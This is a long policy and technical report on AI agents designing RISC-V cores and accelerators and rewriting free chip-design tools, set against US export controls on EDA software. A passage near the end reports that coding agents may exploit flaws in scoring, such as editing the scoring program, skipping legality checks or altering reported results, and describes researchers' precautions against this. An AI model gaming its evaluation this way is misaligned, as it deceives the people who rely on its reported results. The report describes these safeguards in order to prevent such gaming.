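A reproduction gives a better idea of the price. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes how Hsu designed a similar processor in 2026 on one desktop computer with a $200-a-month Claude subscription. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the work, and the larger Opus 4.6 helped plan the pipeline. Hsu wrote specifications of 50 to 100 lines, and the agent did everything else, again using OpenROAD.

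The first of four runs produced a basic processor that completes each instruction in one long clock cycle, and the second produced a five-stage version. The third laid out the five-stage version on ASAP7 at 1.50 GHz, and the fourth increased the clock speed of the same RTL to 1.55 GHz. The four runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes in total and used tokens worth $9.80 at public prices.

The true cost was probably somewhat higher. Hsu's log records about 2,500 output tokens for the run that wrote a 742-line processor, and about three tokens per line is implausibly few. But even if the log missed 99 per cent of the output in all four runs, the missing output would have added only about $18.

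Hsu's processor is simpler than VerCore because it can't multiply. Hsu tested it on 40 short standard programs and gives no CoreMark score. The agent also started the ASAP7 layout from a configuration that the free OpenROAD tools supply for a 32-bit RISC-V core. The reproduction therefore doesn't establish that Verkor overpaid, but it does show that designing a core of roughly this kind takes neither a special system nor much money.

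### What an academic PDK leaves unproved

Both projects report their headline speeds on ASAP7, the academic 7 nm kit for a process that no factory runs. VerCore's 1.48 GHz is therefore a simulated speed on a hypothetical process. Hsu acknowledges that the frequencies would change at a real foundry. The five-stage design also has a layout for SkyWater's 130 nm process, where its maximum speed was 124 MHz. This is the only one of these speeds based on data from a factory that could make the chip. It is about a twelfth of the ASAP7 figure, mostly because SkyWater's process is older.

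A foundry's kit also describes how gates behave in bad conditions, such as high temperature, low voltage or a batch of slow transistors, and a chip has to work in all of them. When Verkor later used ASAP7 for an encryption circuit, the 3.2 GHz speed it reported was for typical transistors. ASAP7 can't show whether a layout would pass a real foundry's rules, or how many working chips a wafer would yield, since no wafers are made with it. VerCore also keeps its registers in ordinary logic and has no caches, so its layout avoids a common difficulty, the need for dense memory blocks designed for a particular factory.

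For this one small job, Design Conductor replaced Synopsys and Cadence tools with OpenROAD, which was already free. It used OpenROAD without improving it, unlike the agents that have since rewritten parts of it.

### Chips that reached a factory

*QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences taped out an automatically designed 32-bit RISC-V processor, QiMeng-CPU-v1, in 2021. A TechPowerUp forum post says the chip was made on a 65 nm process and runs at 300 MHz. This contradicts Tom's Hardware's conclusion that no AI-designed chip exists in physical silicon.

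This processor involved no language model. The method treats a circuit as a function from input bits to output bits and tries to learn the function from examples. It starts with a random circuit, simulates it and looks for wrong outputs. It then repairs the faulty part by splitting the function on one of its input bits, *x*:

f(x, rest) = x · f(1, rest) + (1 − x) · f(0, rest)

Each half has one fewer input and is easier to get right. By repeating the split, the program brought the circuit's accuracy ever closer to 100 per cent, and it finished the logic design in five hours.

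QiMeng-CPU-v1 was correct but wasteful. It performs about as well as Intel's 486 but has about 4 million gates, or 16 million transistors at four per gate, compared with the 486's 1.2 million transistors. A second version, with about 17 million gates, executes several instructions at once and is some 380 times faster. It matches the Arm Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from the 2010s, on an old benchmark called Dhrystone. It was also designed without a language model, although the academy plans to build one into the system.

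The first QiMeng chip predates the 2022 US controls on gate-all-around design tools, so those controls can't have prompted the project. The chip also shows that a Chinese laboratory could automate the design of a simple RISC-V processor five years before Verkor and without American AI.

Other AI-designed circuits have since gone to manufacturers. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents and taped out a small network on a community shuttle, which puts many people's designs on one wafer. The project took five weeks and included computer-checked proofs about the design. These shuttles make tape-out affordable for individuals, but they use old manufacturing processes and produce few chips.

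### Larger designs

Verkor moved on to harder designs within two months. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave a new version of the agent a research paper on TurboQuant, Google's method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory as it works through a text, along with an existing software version of the method. In 80 hours the agent designed VerTQ, a circuit that compresses this data and does the calculations on the compressed form. It has 5,129 arithmetic units and would occupy an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in TSMC's 16 nm process.

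The agent fitted VerTQ to run at 125 MHz on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. It used Vivado, a proprietary program from AMD, so the larger design depended more on American software than VerCore did.

One objection to the first paper is that the models may have learned from the many RISC-V cores on the internet. Krishna and colleagues consider this objection specious, but VerTQ partly answers it, since they say they know of no existing TurboQuant hardware that an agent could have copied. The objection matters little for export controls, because a Chinese company gains no more from an original simple core than from a copied one, and it can download better cores for free. VerCore scores 2.2 CoreMark per megahertz, while NaxRiscv, a free core designed by people, scores 5.02.

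*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) reports NaxRiscv's score and a higher one for a core designed by AI agents. That core works on up to three instructions at a time, out of order where necessary, and scored 5.61 per megahertz on an FPGA at 130 MHz. People set the goals, suggested the main features and approved the work. In one of the team's arrangements, American models from OpenAI or Anthropic did the planning and review, while Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba, did the implementation and analysis. The United States could deny Chinese designers the American models but not Qwen. It's unclear how much worse the core would have been if Qwen had also done the planning and review.

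Startups have made bigger claims. *Redwood* (2026) describes an AI accelerator that Architect Labs' system generated in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. It runs on an AMD FPGA, and Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, says the project "remains a prototype and a projection". According to R&D World's *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, Architect Labs compares the accelerator with a small Nvidia module for robots and similar devices, which is much less powerful than a data-centre chip. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that a processor called Frostbite achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core in tests before manufacture. The advantage fell to 3.83 times on 15 programs that AI had not tuned.

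### From a core to an AI accelerator

Jalapeño, an AI chip that OpenAI and Broadcom announced in June 2026, shows how far these designs are from a data-centre accelerator. Its main piece of silicon is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. That limit is about 858 square millimetres, enough for 175,000 copies of VerCore's layout. But an accelerator also needs several things that no number of VerCores would provide:

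- Memory: Accelerators keep a model's data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor needs an interface that can exchange terabytes per second with them. VerCore has two 32-bit connections to caches that don't exist yet.
- Links between chips: Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange results. Design Conductor 2.0 added a function to an open-source network switch that sums data from several chips. This is useful for training AI, but it is digital logic, and the links also need circuits that drive signals through copper or fibre.
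- Analog blocks: Those circuits work with continuously varying voltages, as do clock generators and temperature sensors. OpenROAD's flow can't generate them from RTL, and their behaviour depends heavily on the factory's transistors. Chip companies often license blocks that have already worked on the same process.
- Packaging: The processor and its memory stacks sit close together on a shared base, which has to carry thousands of connections and survive the heat. Making it takes another specialised factory.

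Synopsys and Cadence sell many of these blocks, so a restricted company might still depend on the two vendors even if its agents wrote all its RTL and ran a free layout tool. In principle, agents could learn to design analog circuits too, but they would need a real PDK for simulation and fabricated test chips to confirm the results.

Verification is also much harder for a large chip. A company can fix a software bug with an update, but a bug in a chip may require new masks, the patterned plates that print the circuits. Krishna and colleagues put the price of a set at more than $30 million for a 2 nm process. Yet they could run only a light test of VerTQ as a whole system, using all 36 layers of a small language model but a context of only 64 tokens, a few sentences of text. They had also told the agent to leave out all error handling, which a commercial chip needs.

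Short tests can miss serious problems. Itoh and Kadomoto's agents once changed how their processor predicts branches, and it used 2.6 per cent fewer cycles for the first 237 rounds of CoreMark. At round 238 it entered a slower state and used about 10 per cent more cycles from then on. An evaluation on the FPGA took 24.5 minutes, including the time to fit the design to the chip, while a full simulation took almost four hours. Simulation is far slower for a chip with billions of transistors, and Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens make most of the emulators used instead.

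The evidence on how the agents' costs grow is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that computing needs rise non-linearly with complexity, which would make large chips impractical. But Krishna and colleagues say that their new system handles tasks 80 times larger, and VerTQ's token cost was only 12 times VerCore's. The models had improved in the meantime, so these figures don't show how costs grow for a fixed model, but they make it risky to assume that token costs will prevent agents from designing large chips. Krishna and colleagues now see human review as the main bottleneck.

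Jalapeño is also the best evidence that AI can already help design a leading accelerator. OpenAI (2026) says that its models sped up parts of the design, that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that sample chips are running AI models in its laboratory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) put the time at about 16 months, counting from when the company began hiring the team. Either schedule is fast, but OpenAI doesn't say how much time its models saved.

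OpenAI also had help that a restricted company would lack. Broadcom turned the design into silicon and supplied networking technology, and Celestica worked on the boards and racks, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat*. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* says TSMC makes the chip on its 3 nm process. AI sped up OpenAI's work but did not replace any of these suppliers.

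### Why RISC-V was already hard to control

The other two major families of instruction sets have owners. Intel and AMD control x86, and the British company Arm licenses its instruction set and processor designs. This ownership gives governments a way to intervene. In 2022, Arm decided not to offer its fastest server cores to the Chinese company Alibaba because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse export licences.

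RISC-V has no such owner. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published a manual for it in 2011, and US export rules generally don't cover published information. RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after members worried about political disruption. Engineers around the world have already downloaded the manual, so a government can't recall it, and they don't need anyone's permission to use its instructions in a processor.

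In October 2023, US legislators from both parties, including Mike Gallagher, Michael McCaul and Mark Warner, urged the Biden administration to act on China's use of RISC-V. Gallagher proposed requiring American people and companies to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. In April 2024, the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks but would have to avoid harming American companies in the international groups that develop the standard.

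Under Gallagher's proposal, Chinese designers could have kept using the RISC-V instruction set but would have had less American help with new features, software and testing. A rule like this could have slowed them down when skilled engineers were scarce. AI agents weaken this kind of control more directly than any other because they supply engineering labour. Being cut off from the shared work would still hurt American companies as much as before.

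For China, the main effect of cheaper RISC-V design is less dependence on Arm and x86. That matters more for phones, servers and the general-purpose processors that feed data to AI accelerators than for the accelerators themselves. Accelerator makers such as Nvidia and Huawei define the instruction sets that their chips use for most calculations, including matrix multiplication, so they don't need Arm's permission to use them.

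Cheaper design could also increase the number of companies making chips. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months. They predict that agents will let teams tape out the most complex designs in three to six months, and make chips worthwhile for markets that are now too small. They also expect less lock-in to particular EDA tools, because an agent can learn a new tool's commands more easily than a team of engineers can. Verkor sells such an agent, and nobody has yet tested the prediction on a leading chip. If it is partly right, regulators will have many more designers to watch, though all of them will need a foundry, and the United States tightened its foundry rules in November 2026.

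Agents could also make it easier to recover from losing a foundry. Moving a design to another foundry means redoing the layout and often much of the RTL, which may take engineers many months. Design Conductor 2.0 restructured its encryption circuit to suit two very different technologies, an FPGA and ASAP7. If agents can do the same with whole accelerators, a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC could move to a Chinese foundry sooner. That foundry's capacity would still limit how many chips the designer could make, and its process would limit their speed.

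## AI agents rewrite an open-source chip design tool

Verkor's agent used the free OpenROAD tools without changing them. In several projects from 2025 and 2026, agents rewrote free design tools, which is a more direct test of whether AI can replace the software that the US government restricted in 2025. The agents improved the tools cheaply, but usually by less than 10 per cent, and the tools from Synopsys and Cadence are ahead by much more than that. More work by agents could close a good part of the gap, but closing some of it requires data that only a foundry has.

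### How agents changed ABC

ABC is a free program for logic synthesis, the step that turns RTL into gates. Yosys, the synthesis tool in OpenROAD's flow, reads the RTL and passes the logic to ABC, which simplifies it. For example, "(a and b) or (a and c)" needs three gates, while the equivalent "a and (b or c)" needs two. ABC then chooses gates from the foundry's catalogue to build the simplified logic, a step called mapping. No practical method finds the best simplification or mapping for a large circuit, so ABC relies on rules of thumb that researchers have added over two decades.

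In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) of Nvidia used a team of AI agents to modify a version of ABC with 1.2 million lines of C code. A planning agent reads the results of each round and decides what to change next. Three coding agents then edit separate parts of the program: the order in which ABC applies its simplifications, the simplifications themselves, and the mapping. All the agents run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers wrote a tutorial on ABC for the first round and then stepped in only when more than ten attempts in a row had failed.

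Once the new code compiles, ABC processes a set of test circuits, and an equivalence checker searches for any combination of inputs that would make the original and processed versions of a circuit give different outputs. If it finds one, the round ends. The system scores the new code only after the checker proves that no such combination exists. The check comes first because a faulty rule that deletes necessary logic also makes a circuit smaller and faster, so scoring only size and speed would reward the fault.

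The check proves only that ABC handled the test circuits correctly, and it could still mishandle others. But chip designers can run the same check on their own designs, so a hidden fault would probably delay them rather than lead to a broken chip.

To score the new code, 87 machines run every test circuit through eight synthesis sequences, using the academic ASAP7 kit. A full round takes two to three hours. If the score improves, the next round starts from the new code, and if it gets worse, the system usually restores the old code.

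The tokens for the whole project cost about $2,400, including $1,400 for studying the existing code. Each later round cost $60 to $80. The total excludes the cost of the 87 machines and the researchers' time, but is tiny compared with what a design software company pays its engineers.

### What people and agents each contributed

Yu and Ren tested their changes in every combination. Their quality score roughly follows a circuit's area multiplied by its delay, so a lower score is better.

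| Version of ABC | Quality score |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.21 |
| With extensions that people had already written | 1.00 |
| Agents also change the order of steps | 0.962 |
| Agents also change the simplifications | 0.957 |
| Agents also change the mapping | 0.988 |
| Order and simplifications | 0.924 |
| Order and mapping | 0.939 |
| Simplifications and mapping | 0.942 |
| All three | 0.917 |

The human-made extensions cut the score by 17 per cent, and the agents cut it by another 8.3 per cent, so people were responsible for about 70 per cent of the total improvement. An agent chose which extensions to include, but researchers, including Yu and Ren themselves, had invented them.

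The gains from the agents' three sets of changes hardly overlap. If they were completely independent, the combined score would be the product of the separate scores, 0.910, which is close to the 0.917 that Yu and Ren measured. Agents might therefore improve ABC further by changing other parts of it, although mapping, the weakest of the three, contributed only 1.2 per cent on its own.

One weakness of the experiment is that it used the same public test circuits to guide the agents and to score the final result. These circuits are also small and familiar. *ForgeEDA* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected a more varied set from 1,189 open-source projects and compared four ways of simplifying logic. "Orchestrate", a recent method that Yu and Ren's agents used as a starting point, performed worst. Gains on the standard circuits may therefore shrink on real designs.

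### Why refining was easier than inventing

The agents did best when ABC already contained something similar to what they were writing. They adjusted thresholds that people had overlooked and changed how the mapper breaks ties so that it favours shorter delays. Their attempts at entirely new algorithms failed more often, with code that didn't compile, crashed, or altered the circuits in subtle ways the agents couldn't debug.

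ABC's structure probably explains much of this. Its parts share data, and a lot of code relies on undocumented assumptions about that data. Changing a threshold doesn't affect those assumptions, but a new algorithm has to satisfy all of them at once. The scoring may also have discouraged new methods, because the first version of a new method has to compete with one that researchers have tuned for years. Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025, so a current model might well do better.

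Agents can still beat experts by refining known ideas. In Nvidia's earlier SATLUTION project, agents worked on SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any set of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Equivalence checkers depend on such solvers. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave the agents five solvers from the field's 2024 competition and ran 70 rounds of changes, scoring each on 800 processor nodes. The best resulting solver solved 347 of the 2025 competition's problems, compared with 334 for the human-designed winner on the same machines.

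The agents had never seen the 2025 problems, so this is better evidence of general improvement than the ABC result. The solvers' answers are also easy to verify. If a solver's answer is that a formula can be satisfied, a program checks the values it found, and if the answer is that it can't be, a separate checker goes through the solver's proof.

The agents needed a lot of human guidance, though. Yu and colleagues wrote rules covering basic solver techniques, forbidden shortcuts and the tests that each version had to pass. In a trial without these rules, 15 of 20 rounds produced a broken or much slower solver. With the rules, 11 versions crashed on some problems, four gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and nine were much slower, but the checks removed them.

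### General improvements and custom tools

Agents have also rewritten the programs that place and connect a chip's gates. Most of these projects measure wire length, because shorter wires generally make a circuit faster and save power.

*Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (Ghose, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that studied OpenROAD's code and research papers, then wrote changes that work for every design. One change shortened the wires by up to 6 per cent and by about 2 per cent on average over 12 test cases, though the wires got longer in two of them. Another change reduced power by 2 to 19 per cent, but every circuit then needed a clock cycle 1 to 10 per cent longer. The agent had partly traded speed for lower power, which a designer can often do without a better tool.

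Other researchers let agents customise the tool for each design. *Evolution of Optimization Algorithms for Global Placement via Large Language Models* (Yao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes EvoPlace, in which GPT-4o rewrote parts of a free placement program called DREAMPlace. Custom versions reduced estimated wire length by 5.1 to 8.3 per cent on average, depending on the set of test designs. A single version for all designs reduced it by only 0.5 per cent on one set and 2.9 per cent on another. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of customising, because the model wrote the general version without feedback from test results.

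*GR-Evolve* (Jafri and Chhabria, 2026) used an AI agent to customise three free programs for global routing, which plans the approximate path of each wire. The largest reduction in wire length was 8.72 per cent, but it came from improving a router that suited the design badly. The agent cut the wiring of one processor from 2.80 to 2.56 metres, while FastRoute, another of the three routers, needed only 2.54 metres unmodified. On ASAP7, the design kit closest to modern manufacturing, gains averaged about 0.4 per cent and none exceeded 1.1 per cent.

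*From Tool Invocation to Source-Mechanism Exploration* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found small gains in OpenROAD's detailed placement, the stage that moves gates into their exact positions. It compared agents that rewrote the source code with a search through 400 combinations of the tool's ordinary settings. Over nine tasks, the rewritten code cut estimated wire length by 1.78 per cent on average, and the best settings cut it by 0.38 per cent. The agents also found legal placements for nine awkward layouts. On seven of these, OpenROAD's two existing methods had failed or run out of time.

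The same study shows why this work is slow. In one test, Zheng and colleagues chose the placement that looked best after the first stage. It had 15 per cent less estimated wire than the alternative at that point, but 21 per cent more at the end. Agents therefore have to run all the stages to know whether a change has helped. Jafri and Chhabria's runs took about a day for each small design, and their largest test design had fewer than 300,000 connections. A block of an AI accelerator can be far larger, so each experiment would take longer.

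Once an agent has written a general improvement, anyone can copy the code without needing the model, but customising the tool requires a capable model for every new design. Zheng and colleagues work mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, and their agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. If they lost access to those models, they would keep the code already written but would need other models, perhaps Chinese ones, to customise the tool for new designs.

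### The distance to Synopsys and Cadence

Even the best of these gains are small compared with the lead that commercial tools have over free ones. Freitas and colleagues found that a small controller was 53 per cent larger when designed with free tools than with commercial ones, and two broader comparisons also found large gaps.

Shi and colleagues ran 20 circuits through Yosys and Synopsys Design Compiler, using a 130 nm kit. Yosys couldn't read four. Its versions of the other 16 were on average 77 per cent larger than Synopsys's and 20 per cent slower. One small arithmetic unit came out 26 times larger, which pulled up the average size difference. The median circuit was about 31 per cent larger, and Yosys produced the smaller version of two circuits.

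In *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research*, Jiang, Kahng and colleagues (2026) took three designs through to a layout. On ASAP7, OpenROAD's flow used 55 to 60 per cent more area for gates than a commercial flow, and 1.9 to 4.7 times the power. It also left 161 to 1,249 violations of the layout rules per design, while the commercial flow left at most three. Jiang and colleagues meant to demonstrate a testing system and say their figures aren't for direct comparison, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But the gap is too large to ignore and agrees with the other studies.

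They also swapped free and commercial tools one stage at a time to find where the free ones perform worse. An encryption circuit used 20.3 milliwatts with commercial tools throughout, 22.5 when only the placement program was replaced with OpenROAD's, 38.8 when only the synthesis program was replaced with Yosys, and 46.3 with free tools throughout. Synthesis alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the extra power, at least in this circuit, which suggests that Yu and Ren chose the right stage to improve.

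But ABC is only one part of synthesis. When Shi and colleagues tested mapping by itself, ABC's results were only about 10 per cent worse than Synopsys's. Much of the gap must come from elsewhere, such as the way Yosys builds adders and multipliers. *Insights from Basilisk* (2024) reports that engineers working by hand gave Yosys better arithmetic circuits and improved the scripts that control ABC. On their processor design, these changes reduced the area by a factor of 1.6 and the longest delay by a factor of 2.3 compared with an earlier free flow, which brought both within 50 per cent of a commercial result.

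On Shi and colleagues' averages, the area of Yosys's circuits multiplied by their delay is 2.1 times the figure for Synopsys's. If the agents' 8.3 per cent improvement in Yu and Ren's study carried over in full, the ratio would fall only to about 1.9. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies used different circuits and starting points. Synopsys and Cadence can also use agents to improve their own code, and they start from a better position.

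### What code can fix and what it can't

Agents improve whatever a program can score automatically, so a useful way to sort the remaining obstacles is by who can score solutions to them. Anyone can do this for some obstacles, but for others it requires a foundry's data.

| Obstacle | Can coding remove it? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys can't read some designs | Yes | Nothing |
| Circuits are too large and use too much power | Mostly | A realistic kit to test against |
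| Routing is slow and leaves rule violations | Mostly | The rules of the real process |
| Predicted speed and power may not match the finished chip | Partly | Measurements from manufactured chips |
| No PDK for an advanced process | No | A foundry willing to share one |
| The foundry doesn't accept the tool for sign-off | No | Certification by the foundry |

People have already dealt with part of the first obstacle. *Basilisk* (2025) presents a new program that lets Yosys read industrial code directly, and a Linux-capable processor designed with the free tools. The 34-square-millimetre chip is substantial, but it uses the German institute IHP's open 130 nm process, which is many generations older than those used for AI accelerators.

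The next two obstacles are mostly programming problems, but the test data limits how well agents can solve them. Most of the projects used ASAP7 or older open kits, and an improvement measured on ASAP7's hypothetical process may not carry over to a real one. For example, if the kit made long wires look faster than they are, agents would learn to use too many of them.

Agents can also exploit flaws in the scoring itself. Zheng and colleagues prevented their agents from editing the scoring program, because an agent that could edit everything might skip a legality check or change how the tool reports its results. Yu and colleagues hid the competition's official score from the SATLUTION agents for the first 33 rounds to discourage cheating. Such precautions prevent cheating but can't correct a kit that describes the factory wrongly.

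Commercial vendors have spent decades building up accurate data about real chips, which gives them an advantage. Their customers have manufactured thousands of designs, and whenever a chip turned out slower or hotter than the software predicted, the vendor had a chance to correct its models. Agents can write a new timing program, but they can't work out these corrections from public code. Even academic researchers rely on the vendors' tools. To compare every layout on the same basis, Jiang and colleagues measured all their results with Cadence's Innovus, including those of the free tools. A company that lost access to Innovus would need another reliable way to tell whether its free tools were improving.

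Certification depends partly on trust. A foundry that certifies a tool vouches that the tool's checks and predictions match the foundry's process. A missed error can ruin an expensive set of masks, so a foundry has little reason to accept a new checker while its customers can all buy Siemens's Calibre.

### What a Chinese foundry could certify by itself

A Chinese foundry could remove most of these obstacles for its own processes because it already has the necessary data. It wrote the layout rules, measures its own transistors, and can manufacture test chips. It can share its kit with a tool developer or declare a tool good enough without permission from the US government or the American vendors.

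Layout checking would probably be the easiest place to start. Once agents had rewritten the checking rules for a free tool such as KLayout, the foundry could run both KLayout and an installed copy of Calibre on thousands of old layouts. Any disagreement would point to a mistake in one of them. The May 2025 letters let Chinese customers keep using installed software, so a foundry could do this even during a similar ban, until its Calibre licence expired.

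Timing would take longer to check, because the foundry would have to make test chips, measure how fast their circuits run at different temperatures and voltages, and compare the results with the software's predictions. Each attempt takes months because the wafers have to pass through the whole factory. Agents can correct the software between attempts, but they can't speed up the manufacturing.

The foundry could also run the agents itself, without sharing its PDK. Yu and Ren's method would work with a real PDK in place of ASAP7, and the agents would then improve the tools for a process that customers can use. The foundry would probably avoid sending a secret PDK to an outside company's servers, so it would want a model that runs on its own computers. Chinese companies publish such models, although nobody has shown that they can match Claude or GPT at rewriting design tools.

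None of the projects described here involved a foundry in this way, so it is uncertain how well it would work. A Chinese foundry might also prefer to certify tools from Empyrean, which can offer support and take responsibility for faults. That would weaken the American chokepoint just as much, and Empyrean's engineers can borrow ideas from the open-source code.

A Chinese foundry's approval would apply only to its own factories, so it wouldn't give a restricted designer access to TSMC's processes. Nor would it make the foundry's transistors faster. But tool quality matters a great deal to a country short of advanced manufacturing, because worse tools produce larger layouts, which mean fewer chips from each wafer. Chinese designers therefore have a strong reason to keep using Synopsys and Cadence for as long as they can. If they lost access, agents that cut a circuit's area by a few per cent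 would let the same factories make more chips.

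## OpenAI and Synopsys build a model that runs commercial design tools

In September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to develop GPT-Synopsys, an AI model that will operate Synopsys's chip design software. Agents that improve free tools could help designers do without the American vendors, but GPT-Synopsys would have the opposite effect, because customers need Synopsys's software to benefit from it. If the best AI for chip design works only with the leading commercial tools, AI could strengthen the EDA chokepoint. So far AI seems to be bringing the vendors more business, though most of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest.

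### What the companies agreed

The two companies announced a multi-year agreement in a 30 September press release, published by Design & Reuse as *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*. OpenAI gets a licence to use Synopsys's tools while it develops the model. The companies will jointly sell GPT-Synopsys worldwide and share the revenue.

General-purpose models can already run design software, as Verkor's agent did with OpenROAD. The companies want GPT-Synopsys to use the tools as well as an expert engineer does. A customer's engineer would set a goal, such as meeting the timing target with less power. Agents would then run the tools, read the reports and change the design, repeating these steps until the design passed its checks. The engineer would review the result.

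The companies haven't explained how they will train the model. They will probably use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Design tools suit this method because they measure the area, power and timing of every attempt. Training this way would take an enormous number of tool runs, which is probably one reason OpenAI needs a licence.

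GPT-Synopsys will run on servers that OpenAI provides, and customers will buy the computing, the model and the tool licences as one package. The companies promise to encrypt customers' designs and not to train on them. Foundries may also want a say, since a layout job needs their confidential PDKs.

All of this is still a plan. The announcement contains no test results or release date, and says only that "early technology engagements" with leading chip companies are under way.

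Synopsys had already used OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's cloud service, to build an assistant called Copilot (Synopsys, 2023). By September 2025, according to Synopsys (2025), its top customers were using Copilot to get help with the tools. Copilot advises engineers, whereas GPT-Synopsys would do much of their work.

### Machine learning before GPT-Synopsys

EDA vendors sold machine-learning tools well before language models could operate their design software. Synopsys launched DSO.ai in 2020, and Cadence launched Cerebrus in 2021. A layout program has many settings, such as how tightly to pack the gates, which engineers traditionally choose from experience. DSO.ai and Cerebrus run the program many times with different settings, learn which combinations work well, and use the remaining runs for the most promising ones.

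Synopsys announced in February 2023 that customers had taped out 100 chips with DSO.ai. It claimed that some had more than tripled their productivity or cut power by up to 25 per cent. heise's *Nvidia's AI is now part of all major chip design EDA tools* gives a similar figure for energy. Cadence claimed that Cerebrus raised productivity up to tenfold and improved power, performance and area by up to 20 per cent.

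"Up to" figures describe the best cases, and they depend on how good the engineers' original settings were. The memory maker SK Hynix reported a more useful result from one project that used DSO.ai. The gates took up 15 per cent less area, but the whole chip shrank by only 5 per cent, because much of a chip is not gates but other things, such as memory.

Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims, partly because EDA licences have often barred customers from publishing benchmarks. The closest independent published result is from Zheng and colleagues, who searched through OpenROAD's settings and found only a slight improvement. But their search covered a single late stage of layout, and a search across the whole process can adjust much more.

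### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the most closely examined case of machine learning in chip design. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues introduced it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). AlphaChip decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Human experts can spend weeks or months on this step.

AlphaChip places one macro at a time on a grid. Once all of them are in position, a simpler program adds the small gates, and the system scores the layout on a weighted sum of three estimates:

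cost = wire length + *a* × congestion + *b* × density

Congestion measures how many wires compete for the same space, and density measures how tightly the blocks are packed. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to reduce the cost. Google first trained the model on other chip blocks so that it could apply what it learned to new ones. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in under six hours the model produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, and that Google had used it for its next AI accelerator.

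Critics doubted that the learning was responsible for these results. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the parts of Google's code that hadn't been released and ran them with the public code on several open designs. Kahng led the OpenROAD project. They compared the results with those of human experts, Cadence's commercial placement program and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old method that moves blocks at random, keeps every change that helps and accepts changes that don't help less and less often as it runs. It usually scored better than Google's method on Google's own formula, and Cadence's program generally produced shorter wires.

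Cheng and colleagues also found that Google's code started from a rough placement made by a commercial tool. When they replaced that placement with one that contained no useful information, the final wires became about 7 to 10 per cent longer. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a chip design researcher at Synopsys, argued more broadly that the *Nature* paper withheld important data and that its method performed worse than both simulated annealing and commercial software.

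Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting mainly that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on earlier chips that gives AlphaChip its experience. The test also used a twentieth as many processes to collect practice layouts and half as many graphics processors, and stopped before the model had finished improving. The test designs used older manufacturing processes than Google's. Goldie and colleagues denied that the rough starting placement mattered, saying the method did just as well without it.

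The critics had a reasonable excuse for leaving out pre-training, because Google didn't release a pre-trained model until September 2024, but the omission still made their test unfair. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum describing the method in more detail.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it kept using it. In 2024 it reported using the method to place 25 blocks of Trillium, its sixth-generation AI chip, with wires 6.2 per cent shorter on average than in experts' layouts. A company is unlikely to put worse layouts into such an expensive product for several generations, so AlphaChip probably helps Google. But Google's continued use doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial program, or that another company could get the same benefit.

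Both sides have financial interests. Markov's employer sells competing tools, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that uses AI to design chips. A neutral trial would need modern chip designs, a fully trained model and permission to publish the commercial tools' results, and few people outside the industry can get all of these.

The dispute has limited bearing on export controls. Even if Google is right on every point, AlphaChip replaces only one step of the design process, the placement of macros, and a designer still needs the other tools. Google's researchers used commercial software to finish the layouts and measure their quality.

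### What OpenAI's models have achieved

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published newer results from its general-purpose models in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. These results suggest what GPT-Synopsys might do. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026).

OpenAI began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to design parts of Jalapeño, its AI chip. The models redesigned adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15 per cent less gate area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the gate area of the chip's vector units by about 13 per cent and its matrix units by about 10 per cent. The company says tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements.

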